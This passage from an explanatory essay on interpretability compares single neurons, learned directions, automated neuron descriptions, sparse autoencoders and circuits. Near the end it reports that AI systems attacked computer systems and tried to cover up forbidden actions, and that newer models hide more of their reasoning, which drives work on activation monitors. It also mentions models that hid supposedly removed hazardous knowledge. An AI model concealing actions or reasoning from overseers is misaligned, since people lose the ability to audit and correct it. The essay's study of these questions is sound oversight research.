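Each row of *A* lists the activations of all the layer's units for one input. *D* holds ten directions, and *Z* holds the strength of each direction in each input. The method, non-negative matrix factorisation, allows no negative numbers in *Z* or *D*, so directions add up without cancelling each other out. Colin and colleagues kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs. This gave each unit a comparison direction derived from the photographs that activated it most.

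They recruited 481 people, each of whom saw either units or directions, not both, and analysed the answers of the 392 who completed the task successfully. In the first experiment, people could sometimes choose correctly without recognising what a unit responds to. If a unit responds to fish scales, for example, the weakly activating pictures may all show dogs, and people can choose correctly just by avoiding the dog. To address this, the later experiments used strongly and weakly activating examples from similar categories where possible.

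| Network | Weakly activating examples | Correct with units | Correct with directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16 | Similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Under the same assumption about guessing, people saw the pattern for ResNet-50 about 52% of the time with units and 70% with directions. Directions from deeper layers were easier to understand, but a unit's depth made no significant difference.

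ResNet-50 was no easier to understand than VGG-16 when people looked at units, but significantly easier when they looked at directions. Its directions were also spread over more units. Newer networks could therefore seem no easier to understand in a study of single units, such as Zimmermann's, because their features are spread out. Two networks are too few to establish this.

Colin and colleagues learned each set of directions from the pictures that most strongly activated a single unit, which gave the directions one advantage over those a researcher would normally find. They have not tested directions learned from all of a layer's activity. They also did not make the task harder by using photographs that produced less extreme responses, so the experiment does not show that people can predict a direction's ordinary responses.

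### How one language model describes another's units

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. The largest version of GPT-2 has 307,200 units. In 2023, OpenAI's *language models can explain neurons in language models* described a way to do the work automatically, using GPT-4:

1. Run 60,000 short excerpts of text through GPT-2 and record each unit's activation at every token.
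2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the unit's highest activations, along with the numbers, and ask for a short description of what the unit responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 only the description and some text, and have it predict the unit's activation at every token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the description's score.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and a score near 0 means they are useless. Just over 1,000 units, or about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports that the average in one layer was only 0.147 and that scores fell steeply when GPT-4 described units in larger models. OpenAI found most of the well-described units "not very interesting".

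Even a score of 0.8 is not very demanding. Suppose a unit is fully on for ten tokens in a text of 1,000, each of them the word "stop" after "don't", and fully off for the rest. The text contains "stop" 15 times. Someone who describes the unit as responding to "stop" would predict 15 activations and be wrong about five of them. The correlation would still be 0.81, and higher if the text had fewer other uses of "stop". The research group EleutherAI similarly criticises this way of scoring for favouring descriptions that are too broad.

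The low scores may also be due as much to GPT-4's descriptions as to GPT-2's units. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, and GPT-4's descriptions improved when OpenAI had it think of counterexamples and revise them after seeing how the unit responded. But a short description could also fail because the unit responds to several unrelated things, or to one thing that people have no word for.

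### A stricter test

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two harder tests to OpenAI's descriptions of units, which GPT-4 had written. The first test requires a unit to activate for every text that refers to the concept in its description and for no other text. The strict definition of a grandmother cell has the same two requirements.

The second test checks whether the unit passes the concept on to the rest of the model. Suppose GPT-4 labels a unit as representing the day of the week, and the model is given "Today is Monday, so tomorrow is". If we replace the unit's activation with the one it has when the sentence contains "Friday" instead of "Monday", the model should become more likely to answer "Saturday".

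Even the descriptions to which GPT-4 assigned the most confidence made many errors in the first test, and the units they described had little or no causal effect in the second. The errors in the first test are stronger evidence against the descriptions, because a perfectly described unit could still fail the second test if other units also carried the information that today is Monday.

### The descriptions of 2026

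A unit that responds to several things needs several descriptions. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a unit's activity into separate meanings, describes each one, and revises the descriptions by checking them against the unit's activations. In three open-source models, its descriptions had higher correlation scores than those from methods that write a description in one pass.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied units in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. AI agents experimented on each unit before describing it, and the researchers then tested the descriptions in several ways.

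In one test, a judge model used a unit's description to tell passages that activate the unit from random text, and was right 95% of the time. Random text is an easy comparison because most of it has nothing to do with the unit. The judge's picks are also less reliable when the unit rarely activates. If the unit activates in one passage out of 100, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't, only about 16% of the passages the judge picks out will activate the unit.

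In another test, the researchers removed a unit and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also used the descriptions to write new text that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The new text is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real, because nobody could have written it by memorising the unit's known examples. But a description can help people write text that strongly activates a unit and still miss other things that activate it.

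Tigges and colleagues also argue that failing to predict ordinary, weaker responses is less of a worry because the model barely uses them. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's chosen experts to zero for each token, its loss increased by only 2.9%.

It is unclear how far this applies to other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many units each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% increase. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which is still well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. But the number of units per token rose about twenty-fold, so explaining a single prediction of the largest model would require reading far more units.

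Cammarata, also at Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A pole is one sign of a unit's activation, so a unit with both positive and negative activations has two.) Cammarata compares this with OpenAI's 2023 study, in which about 1.7% of units were interpretable by the most generous measure. Better tools surely explain some of the increase, but the two figures come from different models and use different definitions. Cammarata admits that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

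### Misleading examples

The examples that activate a unit most also depend on the dataset. Suppose a unit's activation is 5 for battles, 4 for chess games and 3 for football matches. Its top examples will all be battles in a collection of history books and football matches in a collection of sports reports. Each set looks consistent, so researchers using different collections would give the unit different names.

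Bolukbasi and colleagues described this problem in language models in 2021. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists it among the reasons many researchers gave up on single units. Testing on more datasets helps, and may reveal that the unit responds to contests in general, but the unit could still respond to something unexpected in the next dataset.

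testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a related concern about Goodfire's results. One purpose of interpretability is to explain and anticipate a model's behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that works well on ordinary text might be least reliable there.

Synthesised images have a different weakness. A program makes them by starting from noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to increase the unit's activation. They aren't limited to what a photograph collection contains, but they usually look very unlike photographs. Geirhos and colleagues (2024) showed that one can alter a network so that the images synthesised for a unit have nothing to do with how the unit responds to ordinary pictures, because the network can process the two kinds of image differently.

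Geirhos's altered networks show that a convincing synthetic image can misrepresent what a unit does, especially if whoever built the network had a reason to hide it. They do not show that such images are usually wrong for ordinary networks. Photographs from several datasets are a better check, and Zimmermann's participants also found photographs more helpful.

### Sparse autoencoders

If single units mix unrelated features, one can look for directions that separate them. Sparse autoencoders have become the most popular way to do this. The input is *x*, the list of a layer's activations for one token or one patch of a picture. The autoencoder turns it into a much longer list of features, *f*, and then tries to rebuild the original:

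*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x*′ = *Df* + *c*

Training adjusts the weights *E* and *D* and the constants *b* and *c* to minimise

loss = Σ(*x* − *x*′)² + λΣ*f*

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises active features, so most of them are zero for any one input. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Each column of *D* is a direction in the layer, and *f* shows how much of each direction is present. Training usually fixes the length of the columns, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking *f* and enlarging *D*, without making fewer features active. The features have no labels, so a person or another model still has to work out what each one means. They usually do this from its top examples, so all the problems with misleading examples remain.

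Anthropic popularised the method in 2023 with a small one-layer language model. An autoencoder split the activity of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. One of the researchers rated how easy 162 units and features were to interpret, without knowing which were which, and scored the features much higher. According to Cammarata, the median unit scored 0 out of 14.

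The features may be clearer, but they are not the only possible ones. Suppose a layer has one unit for buses and one for lamps, each with an activation of 1 when its object is present. An autoencoder with one feature for each object would describe a street containing both with two active features, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. An autoencoder with room for a third feature could learn the direction halfway between them. It would describe the same street with that feature alone, at an activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. Both autoencoders reconstruct the layer's activity exactly, but the first suggests that the network recognises two objects, and the second that it recognises a kind of street.

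*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Leask and colleagues (2025) that the features of real autoencoders are not a unique decomposition either. It also mentions research in which separately trained autoencoders learned different features, although together the features covered much the same space. A sparse autoencoder can therefore still provide useful descriptions, but finding a "street" feature with one is not enough to conclude that the network itself uses that feature. Single units have the advantage that the network determines what they are.

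### Circuits made of ordinary units

A circuit is a set of parts of a network that work together to do something, such as making a verb agree with its subject. To trace one, researchers estimate how much each unit's activation contributes to an output and keep the units that contribute most. They then check whether the model still behaves the same way when only those units keep their normal activations. If the circuit needs thousands of units, nobody will be able to understand it. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they expected circuits of ordinary units to be too large.

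In tests by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the units in a transformer's layers gave circuits as sparse as those made from autoencoder features. This removes one of the main reasons for tracing circuits with autoencoders, which are second networks that have to be trained and that rebuild the activity imperfectly. The individual units in a circuit may still be hard to describe.

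Shone and Dunlap suggest that part of the difficulty comes from describing units mostly by what activates them, rather than by what they add to the model's output. An active unit in a transformer multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the list of running totals that the model keeps for each token.

One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John" (the software is called John the Ripper). The unit looks mixed when judged only by what activates it, and an automatic description of those inputs does not mention John.

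In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Not contributing unrelated concepts at the same time is a much weaker requirement than responding to only one thing. The "John" unit meets it even though the two facts have only the name in common. A unit can also meet it while being one of many that contribute to the same fact. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, but those units mostly represented related concepts, so a person could still follow how the model had recalled the fact.

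Tigges and colleagues also used circuits to separate a unit's different functions. They grouped its strong activations by which earlier units caused them and which later units they affected. Most units had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the others. One unit that responded mainly to Colorado also had a rare second function involving tornadoes.

Units chosen this way are also useful for practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected units by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training anything on labelled examples. The units generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as a trained classifier. They worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour.

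Selective units also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, and the units helped show how they hid it. These units are useful even though nobody can fully explain the networks they belong to, as are the generator filters that add doors to buildings and the unit that picks out JavaScript.

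### What is a unit for?

Hu and colleagues argue that a unit's selectivity, the network's use of it and its causal role are separate questions. OpenAI gives the example of a unit that is active at full stops. The unit might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. Both accounts fit the same description of what activates the unit, so even a perfect score for that description would not show which is correct.

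Removing the unit could show that the model uses it, but might not show what for. Researchers would also need a test in which the two accounts would lead to different results. If the unit signals a capital letter, removing it should make a capital less likely at the next word. If it counts sentences, removing it might not affect the next word but should cause mistakes later, when the model has to output the number of sentences in the text so far.

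An experiment on zebra finches shows how an intervention can mislead. Temporarily silencing one region of a bird's brain disrupts its song at once, but permanently damaging that region disrupts the song only for a while. Hu and colleagues explain that suddenly silencing the region also disturbs other regions that depend on it. The immediate effect therefore doesn't show that the bird needs the region to sing. Removing a unit from a network without retraining the network is more like temporary silencing than permanent damage.

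They also recommend treating the choice of a single unit as a hypothesis. If researchers find a unit that responds to beds, they should check whether other units carry the same information and whether a group of units explains the network's behaviour better. The right level of analysis may differ from one behaviour to another. Some circuits seem to carry out the same steps in models of different sizes but use different components, which someone studying only the individual components would miss.

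A selective unit is therefore a good place to start an investigation. Researchers can use it to decide which behaviour to test and where to intervene, as the trash and piggy-bank attacks on CLIP and the bed filter illustrate. But naming the unit answers only the first of Hu's questions, and the other two require further experiments.

### From complete explanations to practical tools

Some of the largest interpretability teams have stopped making complete explanations their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026.

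For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to break models down into understandable parts and work out how the parts produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now prioritises research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. The need for practical tools has grown because AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time.

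Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are a promising approach that skips naming individual units or features. They consist of two copies of the model under study. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. In effect, this applies OpenAI's method of describing and predicting activations to many units at once, and uses it as a training goal instead of a test.

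Training does not directly reward these descriptions for being true or easy to read, so it could preserve a misleading sentence that helps the second copy rebuild the activations. Anthropic still finds that the descriptions reveal information about what the activations represent.
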